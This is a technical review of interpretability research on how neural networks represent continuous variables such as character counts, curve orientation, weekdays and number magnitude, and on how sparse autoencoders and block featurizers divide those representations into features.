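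The heads' response curves tile the number of characters left. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of characters left evenly spaced along it. Those two dimensions account for 92% of the variance, and deleting or replacing them changes the line breaks much as the earlier tests on the count did.

Near the output, the model combines the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so their sum preserves both, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not. On real text, this boundary scores a true line break higher than another token 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model does not always predict the next word correctly.

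### The parallel with the brain and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features with place cells on a straight track, and the features for the number of characters left with boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. In both comparisons, preferred distance and tuning width vary from unit to unit. The researchers call these parallels suggestive but imperfect, and they do not claim that the "@@" effect works like a human visual illusion. The tuning is similar, but the values arise differently, since place cells belong to a recurrent circuit that stays active over time.

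They also did not study how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, how it accounts for its own uncertainty, or how it handles words made of several tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a reproduction with freely available models, found that several modern model families also predict line breaks reliably. GPT-2 remained weak even in its largest version, so size alone does not explain the difference.

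The attention head that compares count and width best illustrates what Gurnee and colleagues mean by a complexity tax. Its feature-level description is a table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each line-width feature. If there are about ten of each, the table has about a hundred numbers, and the pattern isn't visible in any one of them. The head can also be described in terms of curves, as a shift with one offset, and the next head is the same shift with a different offset. The table is correct, but it is a needlessly complicated explanation.

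The researchers do not conclude that features are dispensable, since they learned where to look from the features. Their first attempt used only probes and replacements, and it failed. They were looking for a single straight direction, had not separated the count from the line width, and did not expect the width to appear only at line breaks.

Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers plotted them against known counts. They had no such variable for the parts of the task that involve word meaning, so they continued to describe those parts in terms of features.

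### Curve detectors in an image network

The count features exist only in a dictionary trained on the model's activations, so the dictionary may have created the tiling. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is partial evidence against this, because its own neurons tile a variable. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers that respond to curved edges. Each neuron has a preferred orientation and a roughly Gaussian tuning curve, and as a curve rotates, one neuron stops firing and another starts. The preferred orientations span the full 360°, because a curve that bulges upwards differs from one that bulges downwards.

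Using a method from visual neuroscience, the researchers drew artificial curves, varied their orientation and radius, and recorded each neuron's response. The best drawings drove a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, but radius mattered more. Tightly curved lines activated a neuron over a wider range of orientations, because a tight curve contains more orientations. A tuning curve measured at one radius would therefore give the wrong width at another. Tiny changes to a drawing could also alter the response by several standard deviations, so individual responses are somewhat more erratic than the smooth average suggests.

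Responses to photographs were less clear-cut than responses to drawings. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. Nearly all the strongest responses were to curves, but strong responses are rare, and clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed while sorting.

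The researchers also understood the neurons well enough to build a network by hand whose curve neurons approximate the learned ones (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021, *Curve Circuits*).

The ten neurons leave two large ranges of orientation poorly covered. Cammarata and colleagues suggested that other neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, help to cover these ranges. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found single-curve features for several of the missing orientations, along with features that closely match the known neurons. The network evidently represents those missing orientations in combinations of neurons, so a decoder that used only the ten neurons would miss much of this information.

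Gorton also decomposed one of the neurons with two preferred orientations. It corresponded mainly to three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the mixed feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the autoencoder had not fully separated the two curves. The experiment also shows how much a feature's tuning can depend on a training setting. Gorton offers these results as examples, not a systematic survey, and the autoencoders covered only one branch of the layer.

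Fel and colleagues then applied their block-based method to the same curves. A single block with 16 dimensions stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole circle. The researchers turned an artificial curve through 360° and split the block's output into Fourier components:

| Component | Share of variance | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| First | 59% | 360° |
| Second | 18% | 180° |
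| Third | 12% | 120° |
| All others | 11% | |

The second component has the same value for curves oriented 180° apart, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some of the network's other curve-sensitive neurons respond equally to both. The first three components contained far more of the variance than in a random baseline. This comparison is the evidence, because any closed curve has a Fourier series and finding components proves nothing by itself.

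The shares also test whether one tuning curve could describe the whole family. If evenly spaced neurons had identical Gaussian curves with width σ, the share of the kth component would be proportional to exp(−k²σ²). A width of 36° gives the right ratio between the first two components, but it would put only about 2.5% of the variance in the third, which actually has 12%. The family is therefore more sharply peaked or less regular than this model, and a short description of it needs more than one width.

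Fel and colleagues argue that the sparse autoencoder, not the network, divides the circle into many features. That seems right for the extra features but too strong for the whole family, because the network's own neurons also divide the circle. Each neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, so single neurons have a role in the computation that a rotated set of axes would not. Someone tracing the connections to the next layer still needs to know which neurons represent which part of the circle.

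### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, along a curve and in a straight line, and compared the two. They asked the model simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday.

For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at a late layer over all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the lists √p_i and √q_i, divided by √2. The output curve forms a loop for weekdays and months, because the model gives most of its leftover probability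 to the neighbours of the right answer. For letters and ages, both curves are open.

The researchers then compared distances between pairs of answers. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations matched less well. The lower half of the table concerns steering, and smaller numbers there mean more natural outputs:

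| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

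The similarity function f from the ripple derivation helps explain the low correlations. If all the vectors have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between the vectors for two values separated by u is 2 − 2f(u). When f has a narrow peak, it is close to zero for all but the nearest values, so the distance quickly levels off at about √2. The vectors for ages 20 and 40 are then about as far apart as those for 20 and 80. With only seven weekdays, most pairs are close enough that the distance still depends on how many days separate them.

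The high correlations along the curves are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, with fairly even steps, would give a correlation close to 1. Steering is a better test because it can fail. Wurgaft and colleagues took pairs of answers and replaced the activation with each of 50 points between them, either along the curve or on a straight line. The most probable answer moved through the values in order along the curve, but on the straight line it jumped between distant values, which the researchers call teleportation.

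The straight path cuts across the space inside the curve, where ordinary questions never put the activation. A point on the way from value a to value b is (1 − t)v(a) + t v(b), with t running from 0 to 1, and its similarity to the vector for some other value s is

(1 − t) f(s − a) + t f(s − b)

Suppose f, the similarity between the vectors for two ages, is close to zero when the ages are more than a few years apart. The midpoint of a straight path from v(20) to v(60) then has a similarity of about 0.5 to both endpoints and about zero to v(40). If the later layers favour the answer with the most similar vector, the output will stay near 20 for the first half of the path and then switch to 60 without passing through 40. If the path follows the curve instead, the activation reaches v(40).

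Weekdays behave somewhat differently because there are few of them and their curve is closer to a plain circle. If f were exactly a cosine, the point halfway along the straight path from Monday to Thursday would have a similarity of 0.20 to Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.05 to Monday and Thursday, compared with 1 for a weekday's similarity to itself. The signal for every day would be weak, so the model could predict an unrelated word instead. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the company's own account of the work, reports that some of the words predicted on the straight path are not days of the week.

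Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by comparing each output distribution p with the nearest distribution q on the curve of natural outputs, using −log Σ √(p_i q_i), which is zero when the two are identical. Summed over the path, this distance was on average 2.8 times as large for straight steering as for steering along the curve. Steering along the curve did not eliminate the problem, particularly for ages.

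They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output follow its own natural curve. The path they found matched the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, against 0.23 to 0.42 for the line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, against 0.24 for the line. They confined the search to 32 of the dimensions in which they had fitted the activation curve, so part of the agreement may come from that restriction.

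The method also works with two variables at once. The model was given long sequences of words generated by random steps on a 5 × 5 grid, with an arbitrary word assigned to each position. Its activations came to form a curved sheet. Steering along one of the sheet's coordinates moved the predicted position up or down the grid while hardly moving it sideways. Steering along straight paths again made the predicted position jump.

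In another test, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering the activations in a straight line blurred the car, which then jumped to its destination, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly uphill. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, but this is weak evidence because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the same activations, so the two sets of distances were not independent.

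A blog post, *Single Token Geometry 04*, objects that these manifolds are only curves fitted to averages, and that the match between activations and outputs has been observed but not explained. The first point is fair, and the method also requires knowing the variable and the order of its values in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks where the answer is the variable itself, and that they steered the output directly. The character count is a stronger case in this respect, because it is an intermediate quantity that the model never writes down. It is unclear whether a trait such as flattery has a comparable curve.

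Turning up a single feature moves the activation in a straight line. These results therefore suggest that changing a count represented by a family of narrow features, say from 40 to 60, would involve turning down the features active at 40 as well as turning up those for 60. Otherwise, the activation will contain both counts. Gurnee and colleagues did the equivalent when they subtracted the average for the old count before adding the average for the new one.

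## Experiments on how sparse autoencoders divide a continuous variable

The ten character-count features come from a trained dictionary, and another method might have described the same curve without dividing it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks more generally whether odd behaviour in a sparse autoencoder reflects the network or a distortion introduced by the autoencoder. For families of narrow features, there is a good theoretical reason to suspect a distortion.

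### Why a sparsity penalty can cut up a curve

In the version that Dorrell studies, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features:

|x − Σ z_i d_i|² + 2λ Σ z_i, with every z_i ≥ 0

The directions d_i all have length 1, λ sets the size of the penalty, and the formula again omits a constant vector.

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Rebuilding a point at 45° takes a strength of 0.71 from each of two features, or 1.41 in total. A feature pointing at 45° would rebuild the same point with a strength of 1. The error is zero either way, so the penalty favours adding the feature. With n evenly spaced directions, the average total strength for an exact reconstruction is tan(π/n)/(π/n):

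| Directions around the circle | Average total strength |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |
| No limit | 1 |

Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary, the best solution has one feature for each ray, or direction from a central point, along which data points lie. Points on the same ray can share a feature, so a concept that varies only in intensity does not split. A curve that bends around the centre does split, because each of its points lies on a different ray. The penalty limits this splitting, because a new feature cannot help once every point's error is below λ.

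Keeping only the k strongest features creates a similar incentive, as Fel and colleagues point out. A circle occupies two dimensions, so reconstructing a point on it exactly takes two active features. With twelve directions 30° apart, one active feature captures about 98% of the variance, which leaves the second slot free for a different concept.

This theory describes an ideal dictionary, and a real encoder may not find the best strengths. But at least one of the theory's predictions is accurate in practice. An optimal dictionary should not contain a feature that turns on only while another is on, such as one for labradors alongside one for all dogs. Dorrell checked 3,700 frequently active features in a published GPT-2 dictionary and found no pair that broke the corresponding condition on text that resembled the training data. Some pairs did break it on French, German and computer code.

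### How many features one manifold can absorb

If dividing a curve among more features always helps a little, a larger dictionary might keep adding features to curves it already covers instead of finding new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen.

They treat training as a problem of dividing N dictionary features among the concepts in the data. Concept i occurs with frequency p_i and receives n_i features, which leave a loss of L(n_i) whenever it occurs. Training then minimises

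Σ p_i L(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

This assumes that each feature represents only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. If every concept were an on-or-off direction, one feature would be enough for each, and a dictionary of N features would represent the N most common concepts.

For manifolds, suppose that frequency falls with rank as p_i ∝ i^−(1+α) and that loss falls as L(n) ∝ n^−β. An extra feature for concept i then reduces the total loss in proportion to p_i n_i^−(1+β). At the optimum this saving is the same for every concept, so

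n_i ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, γ exceeds 1, and the most common concepts take up a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the most common manifold takes up about a third of the features, and making the dictionary ten times as large yields only about five times as many concepts.

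A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were simple directions, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

The values of α and β in real networks are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues looked at how often features activate in dictionaries for Gemma 2, an open language model. They found that frequency fell with rank, with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and suggest that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is in the harmless range. The estimate is also weak because tiling would itself change how often features activate.

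To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on artificial shapes. On a circle, the loss levelled off after dozens of features. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features, with a β of about 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because concepts in real networks vary in intensity.

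The encoder may explain the difference. In the tested designs, a feature activates when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. On a circle of fixed radius, this selects an arc. If the radius varies, a long vector at an angle to the feature's direction can pass the threshold while a short vector aligned with it fails. Dictionaries that keep only the k strongest features select them by relative strength, so a vector's length matters less and the reassuring result may not extend to these dictionaries.

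The evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. Thousands of features packed onto one low-dimensional manifold would have nearly identical neighbours. In some of the Gemma dictionaries, only 10 to 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, those neighbours never activated. In a dictionary for InceptionV1, however, a meaningful fraction of the features had very similar neighbours. These could be tiles or plain duplicates, which a penalty on total strength does little to discourage. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in the harmful range.

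### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

| | Active features | If the manifold is a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | The same few at every point, with changing strengths | A few features that together give the cosine and sine of the angle |
| Shattering | Different ones in each region, with little overlap | Twelve features, each covering 30° |
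| Dilution | Several partly redundant ones at each point, in groups that change gradually | Forty features, about eight of them active at any angle |

All three can reconstruct the activations well, so low reconstruction error is not enough to identify which one a dictionary uses. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Dilution is the hardest to interpret because no small set of features accounts for the manifold.

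To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, with six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices. They placed the shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and added four of them together to make each data point. Then they trained dictionaries of 512 features that allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

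Their main measure directly tests whether the dictionary captures a shape compactly. For each shape, they picked the few features whose directions best explained its known contribution, set all other features to zero, and calculated how much of the contribution the remaining features rebuilt. A circle lies in two dimensions, for instance, so about two features should be enough if the dictionary captures it compactly.

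With the same data, changing only the number of features that could be active changed the result. With very few, unrelated groups of features shared each shape. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when around four features could be active, and with many more, the representation became diluted. The best setting is somewhat surprising, because four of these shapes together occupy ten or eleven dimensions on average.

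The researchers then trained dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B, using five designs that enforce sparsity in different ways. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features and were trained on 500 million tokens. The test manifolds included weekdays, years, colours, ages and temperatures. On average, the variance explained levelled off only when the number of features included was well above the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that all five designs dilute the manifolds.

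The boundaries between features depended on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features separated the weekdays by angle, while those that penalize total feature strength separated them with straight cuts.

The features for years fit Dorrell's theory because they follow either the final digit or the decade, and a final 7 and the 1980s can each occur without the other. The theory rules out having a feature for 1987 alongside one for the 1980s, because the first would turn on only while the second was on. Following digits and decades also requires few features, since ten for the digits and about twenty for the decades could cover the 199 years in the test.

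### Grouping features by their couplings

If a dictionary spreads a manifold over many features, researchers need to find which features belong together, preferably without knowing the variable in advance. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Elad Schneidman and colleagues (2006) had used it for neurons in the retina and found that interactions between pairs of neurons explained most of the correlation in the group.

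The model ignores the strength of each feature and records only whether it is on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1). The probability of a whole pattern is

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is on overall, and J_ij is the coupling between features i and j. If the rest of the pattern stays the same, turning on feature j multiplies the odds that feature i is on by exp(4J_ij). A coupling of 0.5 makes the odds about seven times as high, and a coupling of −0.5 makes them about seven times as low. A coupling of zero means that the two features are independent once the state of all the others is known.

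This separates direct relations from indirect ones. Features for temperature and for months may often be on together because weather reports mention both. If other features indicate that a text is a weather report, then in the model those features can account for the overlap.

The signs of the couplings depend on the regime. They are positive in compact capture, where the same features are on together at every point, and negative in shattering, where one feature being on means the others are off. Dilution gives a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues score a group from −1 to 1 by averaging the signs over all its pairs. If only neighbours among the ten character-count features were ever on together, 9 of the 45 pairs would be positive and 36 negative, giving a score of −0.6, which is nearer to shattering than to dilution.

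A strong negative coupling still links two features. To find groups, the researchers therefore use the size of each coupling and ignore its sign.

Ordinary correlation can easily miss such exclusions. Suppose two features are each on for 1% of tokens. If they were independent, both would be on for one token in 10,000. If they are on together only a tenth as often, their correlation is −0.009, which looks like no relation, but the coupling between them is about −0.58 when the pair is considered in isolation.

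Similarity between the features' directions is also a poor guide. Two features that capture a circle compactly can be at right angles, with a similarity of zero, and features that tile distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising model's couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is on given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction and correlation of strengths both failed to separate them. With so few features, all selected using the known variables, the test cannot show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity.

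The method also worked on a whole dictionary, where it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. But Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround. Features with mixed selectivity blur the boundaries between groups. A feature that responds to both years and prices, for example, would link two unrelated families. Dilution, which affected the Llama dictionaries, adds to the problem because its mixed couplings do not form clear groups.

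Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), however, mention in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried to recover manifolds from vision-model dictionaries with Ising-style couplings and other methods, "but without great success".

### Blocks instead of single directions

The alternative is to group directions before training. Fel and colleagues give each concept a block of b directions, D_g, and a list of b coordinates, z_g:

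x ≈ Σ z_g D_g, with only k active blocks

In two of the three versions, the encoder computes a vector of coordinates, z_g, for every block and keeps the k blocks whose vectors have the greatest length, |z_g|. The third version shrinks every vector and drops those that reach zero. Either way, all the coordinates in a block turn on or off together. Unlike the activations of ordinary features, the coordinates can be negative, so two are enough to represent a whole circle. The length |z_g| measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates give the input's position on the manifold.

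Selection depends only on the length, so rotating the axes within a block changes nothing. Sparsity therefore doesn't favor cutting the curve at particular places, whereas it does when every direction has its own strength.

Fel and colleagues' artificial test used 128 shapes, half of them straight lines, again with four added together at a time. Recovery was 0.93 to 0.97 for blocks, 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and 0.99 for a method given the true subspaces. The comparison was reasonably fair to the ordinary autoencoder, because it could use as many features for each shape as the shape has dimensions.

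Jerpelea and Ananthram independently repeated the test with one of the three versions. Blocks recovered 0.77 of the variance, against 0.36 for single features. Grouping the single features after training raised their score to between 0.60 and 0.65. When some shapes tended to occur together, the grouped features scored only 0.41 to 0.59, while blocks still scored 0.77. Blocks therefore clearly outperform grouping after training, especially when concepts are correlated, as they usually are in real text and images.

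But blocks can also split a manifold. Across ten training runs, lines, spheres, helices and tori nearly always ended up in one block, while other shapes sometimes took two, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. The two blocks usually covered different axes of the shape, whereas ordinary features cover different regions. Both blocks appeared to start learning the shape at about the same time and then specialise. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by making overlapping blocks compete so that only one could be active on a given input, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. In real vision models, however, they found most concepts split among several blocks.

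### Counting the bits

Reconstruction improves whenever a block gets more dimensions, so we cannot use it to choose block size. Fel and colleagues instead used description length, which adds up the information needed to specify the active blocks, their coordinates, and the remaining error, plus a share of the information needed to specify the dictionary.

Blocks save most on the cost of naming. Suppose 10 of 1,000 blocks are active and each has three directions. Naming them takes

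log₂ C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An ordinary dictionary with the same 3,000 directions and 30 active features has to name each feature separately:

log₂ C(3000, 30) ≈ 239 bits

Both descriptions then state 30 numbers, so the blocks save about 161 bits.

This comparison assumes that the ordinary dictionary needs as many active features as the blocks have coordinates. If it tiles the manifolds, it might need only ten. Naming 10 of 3,000 features takes about 94 bits, and the tiles need 20 fewer numbers than the blocks. In Fel and colleagues' formula, a coordinate with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the error they tolerate. If each variance is 16 times δ, each coordinate takes 2 bits. The blocks then need 78 + 60 = 138 bits and the tiles 94 + 20 = 114, so the blocks need fewer bits overall only if they save more than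 24 bits by leaving smaller errors.

Fel and colleagues compared 288 dictionaries trained on DINOv3, a vision model. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance because performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped at that level. When the directions within each block were perpendicular, blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity. The gain was less consistent when the directions were unconstrained, and the best block size then ranged from one to three dimensions. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average.

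These results may not carry over to language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would poorly match the structure of language and video. A character count represented as a curve through six dimensions would also need a larger block than their vision results favour.

Later work has applied and modified blocks, mostly in domains other than language. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with single directions in models that control robots, and illustrates the blocks' advantage with a three-coordinate block that reconstructs a helix.

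Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, observed that grouping directions does not by itself gather a concept into one group, so they used labelled objects in photographs to guide the training of blocks on DINOv3. Language models then judged whether the image regions that most strongly activated a group shared something specific. The guided groups scored 93%, compared with 68% for ordinary blocks trained with the same object losses.

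Guidance also helped with objects whose labels the researchers had withheld. The best single group for such an object detected 66% of the image crops containing it, against 59% for the comparison blocks, with about 5% false alarms for both. But guidance requires some labels, which are not available when the goal is to discover unknown variables.

### Is tiling an artefact of the dictionary?

Fel and colleagues call the presence of multiple features for curve orientation "an artifact of the featurizer", and much of the evidence supports this view. The theory predicts that features will tile a variable even if the network represents it as a single smooth curve. The boundaries between weekdays vary with the dictionary's design, and a single block can hold the whole circle of curve orientations in InceptionV1.

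Gurnee and colleagues found similar character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, which gives some reason to doubt that tiling depends only on dictionary size. If it did, a larger dictionary should divide the curve more finely. But the dictionaries all used the same kind of sparsity, so they could share a distortion. Their agreement shows that the result is stable across dictionary sizes, but it doesn't show that the network itself divides the count into ranges.

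The levelling-off that Michaud and colleagues observed probably doesn't explain this stability, because the count features look like real tiles. The curve lies in about six dimensions, so one feature for each direction along each axis would make twelve, close to the ten that Gurnee and colleagues found. But about six of those twelve would be active at once, compared with only two or three of the count features.

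The features' stable positions probably reflect something in the network. On a perfectly even circle, nothing would determine where one feature's range ends and the next begins, so different dictionaries should divide it in different places. The character-count curve has two ends and an uneven shape, which could lead separate dictionaries to divide it similarly. The slight kinks in the curve rebuilt from the ten features suggest that its corners come from the dictionary and its overall shape from the network.

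Bhalla and colleagues found a similar division when they compared dictionaries of different designs. The features' directions matched poorly, as did their activity on random text, but their activity matched closely on inputs from a single manifold. The geometry was much more consistent across dictionaries than the individual features were.

Tiling is not always an artefact of the sparse autoencoder, since InceptionV1's own neurons also tile curve orientation. For features in a language model, it is safest to assume that the network itself represents the variable along a curve in activation space, and that the number and width of the tiles depend partly on the autoencoder's dictionary. The spacing of the tiles is good evidence about the network only if the same spacing appears in the curve itself.

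## Tests of efficient coding and ring attractors in artificial networks

Efficient-coding theory assumes noisy responses, and ring-attractor theory assumes cells that repeatedly feed activity back to one another. A language model processing text has neither in the usual form, so it is unclear whether either theory applies.

### What could stand in for noise

An artificial network normally has no noise of its own. If each value of a variable produced exactly one activation vector, a decoder could tell any two values apart, however close, and the Fisher information would be infinite. The theory therefore makes no prediction about spacing unless something limits precision.

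The limit could come from variation between contexts, since activations at the same character count differ from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues take their classifier's typical error of 5 characters as a sign of intrinsic noise in the count. The limit could also come from interference: when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions must overlap, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others.

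Researchers can also limit a network's capacity. D'Amato and colleagues trained networks to encode their images of squares in 50 to 5,000 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimate that recording the position and size of every square in the fullest images takes about 511 nats. The networks' Weber fraction, the relative difference needed to tell two numbers apart, fell steadily as capacity rose and reached 0.11 at 5,000 nats.

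The choice matters because different limits favour different codes. Let v(s) be how fast the activation moves along its curve as s changes, and σ(s) the typical size of whatever blurs it. The smallest detectable change is then about σ(s)/v(s). If the curve has a fixed total length, minimising the average squared threshold gives

v(s) ∝ [p(s) σ(s)²]^(1/3)

Suppose small values are more common, with p(s) ∝ 1/s. If the blur is the same everywhere, v falls as s^(−1/3), so large values should lie closer together. If σ² instead grows in proportion to s, the bracket is constant and the best spacing is even.

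Maximising information would give v(s) ∝ p(s) in both cases, although the thresholds would still differ. *Bayesian efficient coding* reports that the objective can also greatly change the optimal code. A match between spacing and frequency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the noise and the objective.

### Common orientations and colours in vision networks

Networks can show the expected pattern without noise or any obvious shortage of resources. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They presented striped patterns at different angles θ and measured each layer's sensitivity:

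D(θ) = Σ (∂y_i/∂θ)²

Here y_i is the activation of unit i. This sensitivity equals the Fisher information only under the assumption that every unit has independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1.

All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. When Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on photographs turned by 45°, sensitivity rose at oblique angles and fell at horizontal and vertical, but some of the original pattern remained. They traced part of what remained to a design in which units pool overlapping regions of a rectangular grid.

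Colour avoids that complication. Sensitivity to hue followed the frequency of hues in the photographs, and shifting every hue by 90° before training shifted the sensitivity to match. These retraining experiments are stronger evidence than comparisons between brains and photographs, because the experimenter changes the statistics and measures the effect.

Benjamin and colleagues explain the pattern by the order in which networks learn. Consider a one-layer linear network that learns to copy its input. The best solution copies everything perfectly, so any uneven sensitivity must come from learning. If w is the fraction of a component that the network copies, and λ is the component's variance across the data, gradient descent from zero gives

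dw/dt = λ(1 − w), so w = 1 − exp(−λt)

When two components have variances of 1 and 0.1, the network copies 86% of the first and 18% of the second at t = 2. By t = 40 it copies nearly all of both. If training stops early, the network remains more sensitive to the component that varies more, and common features tend to vary more across a dataset.

Common features may also be more useful. To separate the effect of being common from that of being useful, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small network to classify the angle of stripes and made the labels for common angles noisier, so that the dataset as a whole contained equal information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles.

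*Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) similarly reports that, in a generative image network, the square root of the Fisher information peaked at the orientations most common in training.

A network may thus give common values more precision because it learned them first, rather than because it divides a scarce resource well. The learning account predicts which values get more precision, but not a fixed spacing rule. In the linear example, w is proportional to variance early in training and almost independent of it later.

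### Weber's law in language models

Cacioli looked for similar effects in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four methods from the study of perception. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and some later ones used Qwen-2.5-7B.

For the first method, which measured geometry, Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. In every layer in the upper half of both main models, the planned range, these distances followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms better than the difference between the numbers themselves. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic model explained 83% to 88% of the variance and the linear model 14% to 32%. Durations and lengths also fitted better on a compressed scale, and Qwen showed the same pattern for numbers.

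The second method tested behaviour with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the numbers differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, which is within the human range, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's was 0.18, with an even wider interval.

Mistral's errors depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers, so its fitted fraction of 0.53 doesn't describe its behaviour well. Mistral also scored only 50% when comparing plain numerals, because its answers depended on the position of the options. That score seems to reflect a failure to answer the question, so it is weak evidence about how the model represents numbers. The base version of Llama, without instruction training, had the same logarithmic geometry but also scored 50% on the main task, so a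 logarithmic geometry is not enough to produce Weber's law in behaviour.

Llama and Mistral also performed at chance on durations and lengths. These questions mixed units, such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes.

The third method, which looked for declining precision at larger values, gave inconsistent results that are hard to interpret. Cacioli defines precision as the inverse of the distance between neighbouring numbers and expects it to fall as the numbers grow. But on a logarithmic scale the gaps between consecutive whole numbers shrink, so this measure should rise, even though points that are closer together are harder to distinguish.

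The fourth method was steering, in which Cacioli found a direction that tracked the logarithm of the number and pushed activations along it. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about 4.1 times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the geometry was most clearly logarithmic, the ratio was only 1.2. The ratios differed less in Mistral, at 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one.

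The later layers may still use magnitude. The direction was fitted in 4,096 dimensions using only 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. Moving the activation in a straight line can also take it off a curved path. And by layer 23 of 32, the model may already have made the comparison, so the stored numbers may have little influence on the answer.

### Does frequency predict the spacing?

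With number frequencies that fall as s^−0.77, as Cacioli measured on web pages, the code that maximises information has

position ∝ ∫ s^−0.77 ds ∝ s^0.23

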